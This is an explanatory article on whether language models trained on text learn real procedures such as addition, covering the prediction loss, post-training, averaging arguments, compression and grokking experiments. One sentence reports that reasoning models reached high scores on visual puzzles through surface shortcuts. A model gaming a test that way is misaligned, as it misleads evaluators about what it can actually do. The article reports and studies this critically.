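# Can language models learn symbolic reasoning by fitting data? The evidence from mathematics and code

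## What a language model is trained to do, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and fit it to a large collection of mostly human writing. The resulting systems can add numbers, write working programs and prove theorems, but researchers disagree about how they do it. Some think a system fitted to text can at best imitate correct work, and that its right answers come from the people who wrote the text it imitates. Others think that predicting correct work well enough eventually requires a system to do the work itself.

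The dispute predates chatbots. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, recounts how Noam Chomsky's objections to statistical models of language, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 objections to neural networks, turned the field towards explicit symbols and rules from about 1965 until the early 1990s. Statistical methods then became dominant again, and today's models descend from them. The question now is whether fitting data can produce the kind of rules that programmers once wrote by hand.

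### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a few digits. The software that prepares text for OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a run of digits from the left into groups of three, with any one or two remaining digits at the end (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026, *AI-rithmetic*), so 1234567 reaches the model as 123, 456 and 7.

Given any text, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, simplified to four candidates, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, the software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The sampling temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most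 probable token. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, so near zero the software almost always picks the most probable token.

Training needs a measure of how good the predictions are, and the usual one is the prediction loss (or cross-entropy loss). Take a text of T tokens, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

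loss = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

Suppose the text continues with "all the", and the model gave a probability of 0.44 to "all" and then 0.77 to "the". Using natural logarithms, the losses on the two tokens are 0.82 and 0.26, and the overall loss is their average, 0.54. If the text had instead continued with "that", to which the model gave 0.08, its loss would have been 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

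Pretraining is the long first stage in which developers lower this loss on a huge body of text, most of it from the web. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every adjustable number in the network slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion such numbers, and its pretraining ran over more than 15 trillion tokens. Some of those tokens are in sentences like "The square root of 4 is 2", where a low loss requires some arithmetic, or at least a memory of it. The loss depends only on the probability the network gave the right token, regardless of whether it reached that probability by recall, a rule of thumb or calculation. Both sides of the dispute can therefore accept the same description of training and still disagree about the result.

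### After pretraining

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may not follow instructions. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, an early GPT model received the instruction to translate "The small dog" into French and went on, in English, that the small dog crossed the road. Developers therefore add further training stages, together called post-training. They train the model on many thousands of instructions with suitable responses, still using the prediction loss. They then collect judgements, from people or other models, about which of two answers is better, and train the model towards the preferred one. Most recently they have added reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems, for example in mathematics, and training reinforces the outputs that an automatic check finds correct. A typical school-level problem asks how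 much birdseed Herman needs from December to February if he puts out a cup a day. A program can check the answer, 90 cups, without judging the quality of the writing.

This matters for the dispute because the last stage rewards correct output rather than resemblance to human writing. Much of the recent progress also comes from this stage. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report describes post-training as an increasingly important source of improvement. The claim that a language model "only fits human text" is therefore fair for pretraining but a poor description of the finished model.

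The other change since the early models is the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. It began in 2022 as a prompting technique. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes in her essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* how Google researchers put a worked example, with its steps, before a new problem. The model then wrote out its own steps and in many cases did much better. Other researchers found that simply adding "Let's think step by step" also helped a good deal. One plausible reason is that a standard network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and every token it writes becomes part of its next input, so it can use intermediate results it has already written instead of working everything out in a single pass. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write long chains of thought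 without being prompted to, because they were post-trained to do so. Researchers disagree about whether the written steps are the ones that produce the answer.

### What makes a task symbolic

Here, "procedure" means what logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets out the conditions. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and, if followed without error, gives the result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry it out with paper and pencil, and needs no insight or ingenuity to do so.

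Long addition is a familiar example. To add 478 and 256, you write one number under the other with the units in line and work from the right. Eight and six make 14, so you write 4 and carry 1. Seven, five and the carried 1 make 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. Four, two and the carried 1 make 7, so the answer is 734. The procedure needs a table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A model cannot replace it with memorized sums, because there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers and only roughly 10¹³ tokens in a large model's training text, so practically none of those sums appear there.

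Running a computer program is the same kind of task. Here are five lines of Python, a common programming language:

```
total = 0
for n in [3, 8, 5]:
    if n > 4:
        total = total + n
print(total)
```

The program goes through the list and adds up the numbers greater than 4. The total starts at 0, stays at 0 after the 3, then rises to 8 and to 13, which the program prints. Any other output is wrong, even if it looks natural, whereas "So long and thanks for" has several reasonable continuations. A list of a thousand numbers would require repeating the same steps a thousand times, with no new rule.

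Mathematical proof only partly fits this picture. Checking a proof written out in full detail is a matter of applying exact rules, which a computer can do, and Lean is a formal language for writing proofs that can be checked this way. A fixed procedure for finding proofs also exists. It goes through every possible derivation, shortest first, and stops when one proves the statement. But the number of derivations grows so fast with their length that this procedure is hopelessly slow for any deep theorem, and if the statement has no proof, the search never ends. No procedure can always detect that case, since Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no effective method can decide, for every formula of standard logic, whether it has a proof. In practice, then, finding a hard proof requires choosing which steps to try. Long addition requires no such choice, so theorems are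 a different kind of evidence from sums.

### Three things people mean by "it has learned the procedure"

Someone who reports that a model has learned to add may mean that it adds reliably, giving the right answer for every input, including inputs outside the range of its training. Testing outside that range matters because a good enough collection of shortcuts can give the right answer on every familiar input. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) reports that very small models trained on sums of two-digit numbers failed on sums of three-digit numbers. The researchers also tested small numbers in the three-digit layout, with zeros in front, because a model may fail on an unfamiliar format even if it has no trouble with carrying. Mitchell would ask for more than correct sums of longer numbers. In her account, a person who can reason about addition in base ten,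 and who learns about other number bases, can quickly learn to add in them.

Reliability is an imperfect test of whether a model has learned a procedure, because no finite set of sums covers every input and a wrong answer does not prove that the procedure is missing. People who know long addition still make mistakes in forty-digit sums, and the definition of an effective method allows for such mistakes. The pattern of errors is therefore often more informative than their number. Someone applying the right procedure imperfectly would make occasional mistakes that become more likely with each extra step, whereas a sudden collapse in accuracy just past the lengths seen in training suggests that the model relies on shortcuts.

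A stronger claim, about mechanism, is that the network's internal states follow the steps of the procedure and drive the answer. For addition, some internal state should represent the carry, and switching it from 0 to 1 should raise the next digit by one. Researchers look for such states with probes, simple classifiers that predict a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. They test the states' role with interventions, which edit that activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. Correct answers alone do not show that a network follows the procedure. Bie and colleagues cite earlier work, mostly on Meta's Llama models, in which a simple sum activated several separate mechanisms, each flawed, that together favoured the correct answer.

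Finally, understanding means knowing why the steps work. A child who understands carrying knows that ten units in one column are worth one unit in the next, and could explain why someone counting in eights should carry at eight. By definition, an effective method does not require this understanding, and the clerks called "computers", who did calculations for a living before electronic computers, did not need it either. A pocket calculator has the mechanism and, within the size of its display, the reliability, but nobody credits it with understanding. Understanding is also by far the hardest of these notions to test, partly because there is no agreed account of it even for people. An essay in Boston Review surveys recent attempts by philosophers of mathematics and finds that no two of them agree. Some look to the underlying plan of a proof, and others to the abilities that let a person carry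 the reasoning through.

### The two positions

Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* sets out the sceptics' views. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a working hypothesis that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training text, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model has seen enough examples of correct steps to assemble a plausible result, which a checker can then accept or reject, but most of the time it has probably not learned the algorithm. Mitchell's doubts are more about trust. Her group found that reasoning models could score highly on a set of visual puzzles by using surface shortcuts. She wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons because people will also use them where nobody can easily check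 the output.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, holds that the model "is reasoning like a human would". He told Quanta Magazine that the best-known negative results, a 2025 study by Apple researchers in which accuracy collapsed on certain tasks, came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not share it. He also points to the speed of the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports that only four years earlier he was impressed when a Google model could draw a line through points on a coordinate system. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander answers the objection that all this is only next-token prediction by separating what shaped a system from how the system works. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but people doing sums are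 still just doing sums. Alexander cites work at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts the end of a line of text. The network does something close to counting, keeping track of how many characters the line already has and comparing that with the expected length. This establishes that training on prediction *can* produce a calculation, but not how often it does, which is most of what Kambhampati is asking.

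Neither side denies that the models often get hard problems right. Mitchell's summary of the evidence on reasoning models begins by saying that the technique works. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that writing intermediate text improves the models' results, but criticise the idea that the text is a record of reasoning. Neither side disputes the most striking result so far, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026, working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, as the journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge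 has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", while giving much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) jokes at the sceptics' expense in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, which uses a dismissive nickname for language models. But he also expects that mathematicians will not be satisfied until they can reconstruct and explain the ideas themselves, which may take years.

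The two positions predict different things. If Kambhampati is right, accuracy should fall once problems need longer chains of steps than training has covered, and each new model should extend that limit, unevenly, without removing it. If Bubeck is right, the collapses seen in 2025 were defects of particular models, and better training should eliminate them. Old experiments can make the sceptics' case look stronger than it is. Every researcher interviewed for the Quanta essay accepted that failures on some reasoning tasks, especially those of smaller models with public weights, may not apply to the newest commercial systems, whose workings are trade secrets.

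## Does learning from human text mean copying the average human?

Sceptics can argue from the training objective alone, without experiments. Pretraining lowers the prediction loss on human text, and that loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match what people actually write. What people write is mostly ordinary work with ordinary mistakes. They conclude that the model will produce the same kind of work, and will never be better at addition, or anything else, than the people who wrote its training text.

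*Large Language Models Are Designed to Be Average*, a post on the blog of the software company Atomic Object, argues that a model trained on all the code on the web will settle on the common solution rather than the best one, because the web has dozens of hasty algorithms for every elegant one. The post calls this "mathematically inevitable". Russ McBride (2026) makes a similar argument in *Mean Articulation Machines*, published in a management journal. He argues that a model gives rare ideas so little probability that it practically never produces them, and that scientific breakthroughs are therefore out of its reach. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced eight months later, as Williams reported, is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. But today's systems also go through training that does not imitate people, so the argument could still be right about pretraining.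 McBride admits that "mean" is a loose metaphor, since models do not output the simple mean of their training data.

### The best predictor of human answers

Suppose that the sum 27 + 15 appears many times in the training text, each time with an answer from a different person. Of these people, 80% write 42, and the other 20% forget to carry the 1 and write 32. Assume that each answer is a single token and that nothing earlier in the text gives away which kind of person is writing. If the model gives a probability of p to 42 and 1 − p to 32, its average loss on the answer is

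loss = −0.8 × log p − 0.2 × log (1 − p)

The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.50 at p = 0.8 and 0.64 at p = 0.95. As p approaches 1 it grows without limit, because the model is then giving almost no probability to an answer that one person in five wrote. The loss is lowest at exactly p = 0.8, and for any other split it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people who gave each answer. A pocket calculator, which gives 42 every time, would have an infinite loss on this text.

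The averaging argument is correct so far, but the word "average" is misleading. The best predictor reproduces the mixture of people's answers, so each answer it outputs is one that somebody gave. It gives a probability of zero to 40, the mean of these answers, because nobody wrote 40.

A model that matches people token by token also matches them over longer passages. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves this for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one in today's chatbots. The proof uses a checker, a network of limited size that reads the beginning of a human text and the next k tokens and tries to tell the model's continuations from people's. If any checker could do this, its output could be used to lower the loss by moving probability away from the continuations it flags. So once a slightly larger model can hardly lower the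 loss any further, no checker of that size can tell the continuations apart.

Cao and Vempala illustrate the theorem with a training text of correct calculations and deductions that a small network could check. A model that made mistakes would fail the check, so the model the theorem describes must write correct derivations. The averaging argument therefore applies only if the text contains mistakes, and even a reader who accepts its first steps can expect correct work where the people were mostly correct. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss for a network of that size, which nobody can guarantee in practice. The bound on the network's running time also grows exponentially with the length of the passage, although the network is not very large.

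Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved the averaging argument as a theorem in *Transcendence*. In their setup, each expert has their own probabilities of giving each possible answer to each question. One expert, picked at random, answers each question in the training text, and each answer gets a score for quality. The model with the lowest loss then gives every answer the average of the experts' probabilities for it. If the model samples from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, so at least one expert does as well or better, whatever the test questions are. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent anything. In the example of 27 + 15, if eight people in ten always carry and two never do, the model is right 80% of the time and the eight who carry are right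 every time.

### Taking the most probable answer

The theorem applies to a model that samples from its learned probabilities unchanged, but a model doesn't have to be used that way. Sampling at a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of 0.8 for 42 and 0.2 for 32 are squared to get 0.64 and 0.04, and rescaling raises the share of 42 to about 94%. At 0.1, the model writes 32 about once in a million attempts, and near zero it practically always writes 42.

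Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the people in the training text, and they prove that the vote can be more accurate than any of them. The simplest case is random error. If everyone randomly forgets to carry on one sum in five, each person is right 80% of the time, while the model at a low temperature is always right. The vote also works when people know different things. Suppose one writer always gets sums right but picks at random among ten possible answers for dates, and another always gets dates right but guesses at sums in the same way. An equal mixture of the two gives the right answer to any question a probability of 0.55 and each wrong answer 0.05. On a test with equal numbers of sums and dates, each writer scores 55% on average and the model at a low temperature scores 100%.

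Lowering the temperature removes mistakes that people make independently, but like a majority vote, it fails when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of people forgot the carry in 27 + 15, the model would write 32 in 60% of cases at a temperature of 1, in 69% at 0.5, and in almost every case near zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill. They started with about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, each written as a line of text listing the moves and the result. They trained networks with 50 million adjustable numbers to predict this text, each using only games by players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The text contained no boards, rules of chess or player ratings. To measure its strength, each network played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.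 A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. On the usual scale, a player with a 450-point lead should score more than 90% of the points, so the network capped at 1000 was far stronger than anyone whose games it had learned from. The network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

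The gains came mostly from a few positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each of the weakest network's moves at temperatures of 0.001 and 1. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that a low temperature works like a vote among players. A weak player may play reasonably well and then ruin the game with one blunder, but different players blunder in different ways, so each blunder gets few votes.

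Zhang and colleagues think the third network did not improve because the vote needs people who disagree. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in the games with higher caps. On their account, a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The explanation is plausible, but the chess evidence comes from only three networks, and the researchers did not vary the diversity of the games while keeping the players' skill constant. They did find the same dependence on diversity in a small artificial task, in which five simulated experts sorted data points into ten classes.

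Their measure of variety leaves out most of the middle of the game, because after about the sixteenth move nearly every position in the data is unique and there are no votes to count. The network can only estimate what people would play there from what they played in other positions, which is already a form of generalisation. Sums of twenty-digit numbers pose the same problem. The majority vote can explain why a model is more reliable than its sources on the questions they answered, but not how it could get the right answer to a sum that nobody has ever written down. Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that the test resembles the training data, and they say that their results show the model removing errors and are not evidence of novel abstract reasoning.

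### Which people the prompt picks out

In the example of 27 + 15, nothing in the text showed who was writing. Real text often contains clues about the writer, and the best predictor uses them. Suppose that half of all writers get 95% of their sums right and the other half only 50%. Without context, the best predictor gives the right answer a probability of 72.5%. If the writer has already got three sums right on the same page, the writer probably belongs to the more accurate half, and the probability rises to 89%. If the page contains just one sum, and it is wrong, the probability falls to 54%. A prompt that reads like a good textbook should have the same effect as the three correct sums. Zhang and colleagues found a sign of this in chess networks. The activity inside the networks reflected who the players were, as well as who was winning, even though the networks received no information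 about the players except their moves.

This weakens the theorem about the best expert, because the proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any question. In practice, people who know nothing about group theory rarely write about it. Zhang and colleagues note that without this assumption a model might beat the best expert even without a low temperature, by giving more weight to different experts on different questions. McBride takes the prompt into account, arguing that the model expresses the centre of gravity of the part of its training data that the prompt brings up, so a good prompt leads to the conventional wisdom of better-informed people.

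On a single kind of question, choosing among writers can raise the model's accuracy only to that of the best ones, which is 95% in the example. Any further improvement has to come from something else, such as sampling at a low temperature. The choice also depends on clues in the text. People often write wrong answers in confident, well-edited prose, and a prompt cannot separate them from people who are right if their prose looks the same.

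Once a model starts writing, its own output becomes part of the prompt. A commenter under Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explains an objection that the computer scientist Yann LeCun bases on this. If a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen was captured, it will go on to predict text in which the queen is gone. Chess books do not contain that kind of mistake, so the text is now unlike anything in the training data, and each further token may make it less like that data. Another commenter replied that people also misread positions and then correct themselves, and that a model could do the same. A third had found that ChatGPT, at the time, almost never recognised its illegal chess moves as illegal when asked to check them. Today's reasoning models are a better test of the objection, because post-training rewards them for reaching a right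 answer at the end of a long text, whatever mistakes they make on the way.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, goes further and denies that human text sets any ceiling on a model's ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list of numbers with their prime factors. A person can choose the primes 53 and 61, multiply them, and write "3233 = 53 × 61". A model reading from left to right sees 3233 first and has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying them, and vastly harder for large numbers. A model also has to predict the experimental results in a scientific paper, which the scientists only had to observe and write down.

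*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk, gives a similar example without numbers. A student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before answering, so the transcript contains only the question and the answer. If the answer is new, a model that predicts it correctly must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

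Yudkowsky applies the same idea to mistakes. He argues that models learn to predict human errors, which takes more skill than making them. In the example sum, a model that gives 32 a probability of 0.2, and almost nothing to 37 or 52, needs some way of finding the answer people get when they forget the carry. To give 42 a probability of 0.8, it also needs the right answer. It could have memorised both answers for one short sum, but not for long sums. The best predictor of careless writers would therefore be able to add with and without the carry, and would be better at addition than those writers. Lowering the temperature would then be enough to get the correct answer.

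The weak point in this reply is the gap between the best possible predictor and the model that training actually produces. One commenter pointed out that we can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what the loss function favours in principle. The difficulty of a task does not guarantee any minimum level of performance on it. Another commenter saw no reason to think that networks of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could ever predict that well. Yudkowsky accepts this for factoring, saying in the post itself that GPT will obviously fail once the primes are large. Cao and Vempala prove that models which write from left to right must fail on such prompts once the numbers are large enough, assuming, as is usual, that no efficient method of factoring exists.

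In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, defenders argued that he was only attacking the idea that human text limits a model to human-level ability. A better-than-human predictor has a lower loss than a human-level one, so the training objective continues to favour improvement beyond the human level. The critic who had objected that a hard training task doesn't imply a capable model accepted this broader claim. Both sides therefore agree that human text sets no limit in principle, but disagree about how far a particular network gets. A later reviewer added that by 2024 the question no longer mattered in practice, because developers were no longer training models only to predict human text.

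Prediction favours a correct procedure where people usually get the right answer, or where the text records something that really happened. Elsewhere, the averaging argument is still largely right. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), a blog post, describes an argument that overlooks this limit and was once common among people who thought that larger models were all that AI needed. After "5 + 4 =" the next token should be 9, so a good enough predictor has to learn mathematics. By the same reasoning, it should be able to complete "The solution to alignment is:" with a real solution to the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. But nearly everyone who writes "5 + 4 =" continues with 9, while nobody who has started a sentence about the solution to alignment has had one. The best predictor would therefore continue with the sort of proposal that people make.

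Sums belong to the favourable kind, but a model doesn't necessarily have to learn to add. Alexander suggests that children learn addition partly because only addition lets them correctly predict how the teacher will finish the sentence "three plus three is". But memorising the answer to that sum works equally well.

### The shortest description of a million sums

People usually expect a model to learn a rule instead of a memorised table because a rule takes up less space. Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent problems. With a suitable code, a token that a model gave a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to store, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. In general, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The prediction loss is the average of this number, so, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains, a model with a lower loss on a text can be used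 to store that text in fewer bits and still recover every character.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model trained mainly on text can also compress images and sound. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The standard lossless formats, PNG for images and FLAC for sound, reached 58.5% and 30.3%. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, which is much larger than the files.

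The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang brought this idea to a wide audience in a New Yorker essay of February 2023, comparing ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding detail. He wrote that the best way to compress a file of a million arithmetic problems and their answers would be to work out the principles of arithmetic and store a calculator program in place of the answers. He argued that GPT-3 had not found those principles.

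Suppose a compressor has to store a million sums of two random five-digit numbers, with their answers. The two numbers in each sum take about 33 bits, and no rule can reduce that because they are random. The answer takes about 17 more bits if the compressor treats it as unrelated to the numbers, and none if the compressor can add. Over a million sums, addition saves about 2 megabytes, and a program for it fits into a few hundred bytes.

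But a compressor can save most of the bits without the full procedure. If it had the table of one-digit sums but guessed every carry, it would need at most 4 bits for each answer, one for each of the four columns that can receive a carry, and so would save at least 13 of the 17 bits. Saving the rest requires keeping track of the carry, so a network can lower its loss a great deal with a shortcut before it gains anything from the rule.

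*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported a similar pattern for GPT-3, which got 100% of two-digit additions right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. On additions and subtractions, its accuracy was 25 to 26% with four digits and 9 to 10% with five. In many wrong answers, the model had failed to carry a 1. The researchers took this as a sign that it was trying to calculate rather than looking up answers in a memorised table, whereas Chiang took the decline on longer numbers as a sign that it had not learned arithmetic. Both interpretations are consistent with a model that had learned the table of one-digit sums but only part of the carrying. Models have become much stronger since, but Bie and colleagues found in 2026 that frontier models' accuracy still falls as numbers get longer.

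Compression is a matter of degree. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper that links understanding to this kind of compression, uses the history of astronomy as an example. Tycho Brahe carefully recorded the positions of the planets, Johannes Kepler found that they move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton found the law of gravity that explains the ellipses. Each step described the motions through a deeper structure. For adding numbers, the corresponding steps are a list of sums, a set of shortcuts and the carrying procedure. Lower loss may indicate that a network has moved along this sequence, but loss alone does not show how far.

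*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, agrees with Chiang that language models compress their training text but rejects his comparison with a blurry image. It compares a model to orange juice concentrate, where a factory takes out the water and the customer adds it back. Any Wikipedia topic has many possible articles as good as the real one. A useful short description combines a program for the whole set of such articles with a random choice that picks one of them. In the file of sums, the set is all correct sums of five-digit numbers, which the adding program describes, and the random choice is the 33 bits that specify the two numbers. A blurred copy of the file would have some wrong digits, while the program would produce only correct sums, including ones that were never in the file.

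The post does not claim that training finds such a program, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every text, and a practical model also has to produce its output in a reasonable time. *From Imitation to Prediction, Data Compression vs Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a file containing gigabytes of digits of π. A program of a few thousand bytes could generate the file, but a compressor would first have to recognise that the digits are those of π.

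Pretraining also differs from compression in a way the analogy hides. The shortest description of a file includes the program that decodes it, so storing a huge table of answers in that program makes the description longer. In pretraining, developers fix the size of the network in advance, and the loss measures only how well it predicts the text. If the network has room for a million sums, storing them all does not raise the loss. Llama 3.1 saw far more tokens than it has parameters, so it cannot have memorised everything, and a rule for addition would leave more space for other things. But this favours learning the rule only indirectly, and for a small set of sums it may not favour it at all. A network that has stored every answer and a network that adds can have the same loss on the sums they trained on, and differ only on sums that neither has seen.

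## Two small networks: one learns modular addition, one fails at multiplication

The cleanest way to tell whether a network has learned to add or has only memorized answers is to choose a task small enough to list every problem, train the network on some of them, and test it on the rest. Modular addition is one such task. It works like a clock, where seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock because the count starts again after twelve. Mathematicians write this as 8 + 7 = 3 (mod 12) and call 12 the modulus. With a modulus of 97, there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible addition problems.

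In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on parts of such tables. In each layer of a transformer, an attention step lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions, and a small conventional network then processes what each position has collected. These transformers had two layers and about 400,000 adjustable numbers, more than enough to memorise the table.

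The network received each number as a separate token with no digits inside it, so nothing in the input showed that 12 and 13 were related. It had to learn any structure from the sums themselves. Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in a Sudoku.

### Perfect on the training sums, at chance on the rest

Power and colleagues' best-known result is for division with a modulus of 97. For a network given only arbitrary symbols, this is the same task as subtraction with a modulus of 96, apart from the problems that involve 0. They trained the network on half of the table, and it got nearly every training problem right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy then climbed, getting close to perfect after nearly a million steps. They called this late improvement grokking. Anyone who had stopped the experiment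 at 10,000 steps would have correctly concluded that the network had only memorised its training problems.

The wait depends on how much of the table the network sees. With a large share, accuracy on the training and held-out problems rises almost together, but the wait grows steeply as the share shrinks. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near a share of 25 to 30%, each percentage point removed added 40 to 50% to the median wait. On some tables, the network failed to generalise at all. For x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), it only memorised the training problems, even with 95% of the table to learn from, so a short formula behind the data does not guarantee that training will find it in a reasonable time.

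In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training, about 3,800, and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training set before rising to nearly 100%. The same happened in each of five runs from different random starting points. The researchers then analyzed the trained network to find out how it added.

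### How the network adds

The network turns numbers into angles, adds the angles and converts the sum back into a number. On a 12-hour clock face each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Their sum is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3. Because a full turn leads back to the same position, the network needs no separate rule for starting again after twelve.

A network handles lists of numbers and has no built-in notion of an angle. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which makes 8 the pair (−0.50, −0.87) and 7 the pair (−0.87, −0.50). To add the angles, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

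cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 8 and 7, the cosine is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the angle is 90°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between this angle and the answer's angle. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The network outputs the answer with the highest score, which is 3.

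With a modulus of 113, the neighbours of the correct answer score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. The network widens the margin by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Suppose the 12-hour clock had a second dial on which each hour moves the hand 150°. The answer 3 scores 1 on this dial too, for a total of 2. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score −0.87 there, so their totals are 0. The best wrong answers are now 1 and 5, with totals of 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five such circles.

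They tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five circles from its output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five circles cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been noise. When they blocked the ten directions through which the neurons influence the answer (a cosine and a sine for each circle), the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with values computed from the formulas did not change accuracy.

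The network learned a procedure from training data that contained only sums and their answers, with no trigonometry or worked steps. This meets the demanding sense of "learned the procedure", in which internal states follow the steps and produce the answer. Whether the procedure extends to longer sums can't be tested, because a table with a fixed modulus doesn't contain any.

### Why training moves on from memorising

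Once the network has memorised its training sums, the prediction loss is close to zero and causes little further change. Weight decay, a standard addition to training, keeps changing the network by shrinking every adjustable number, or weight, by a small fraction at each step. A weight shrinks towards zero unless the prediction loss counteracts the decay. Memorising takes separate adjustments for thousands of unrelated sums, whereas the circles use the same weights for all of them, so the circles fit the training sums just as well with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore pushes the network from memorising towards using the circles.

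Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by measuring, throughout training, how well the network did with only the five circles and how well it did without them. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the circles. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it relied on them more and more, although its accuracy on new sums barely changed. Then, up to about 14,000 passes, weight decay removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only at this stage, after the network had been building the procedure for thousands of passes.

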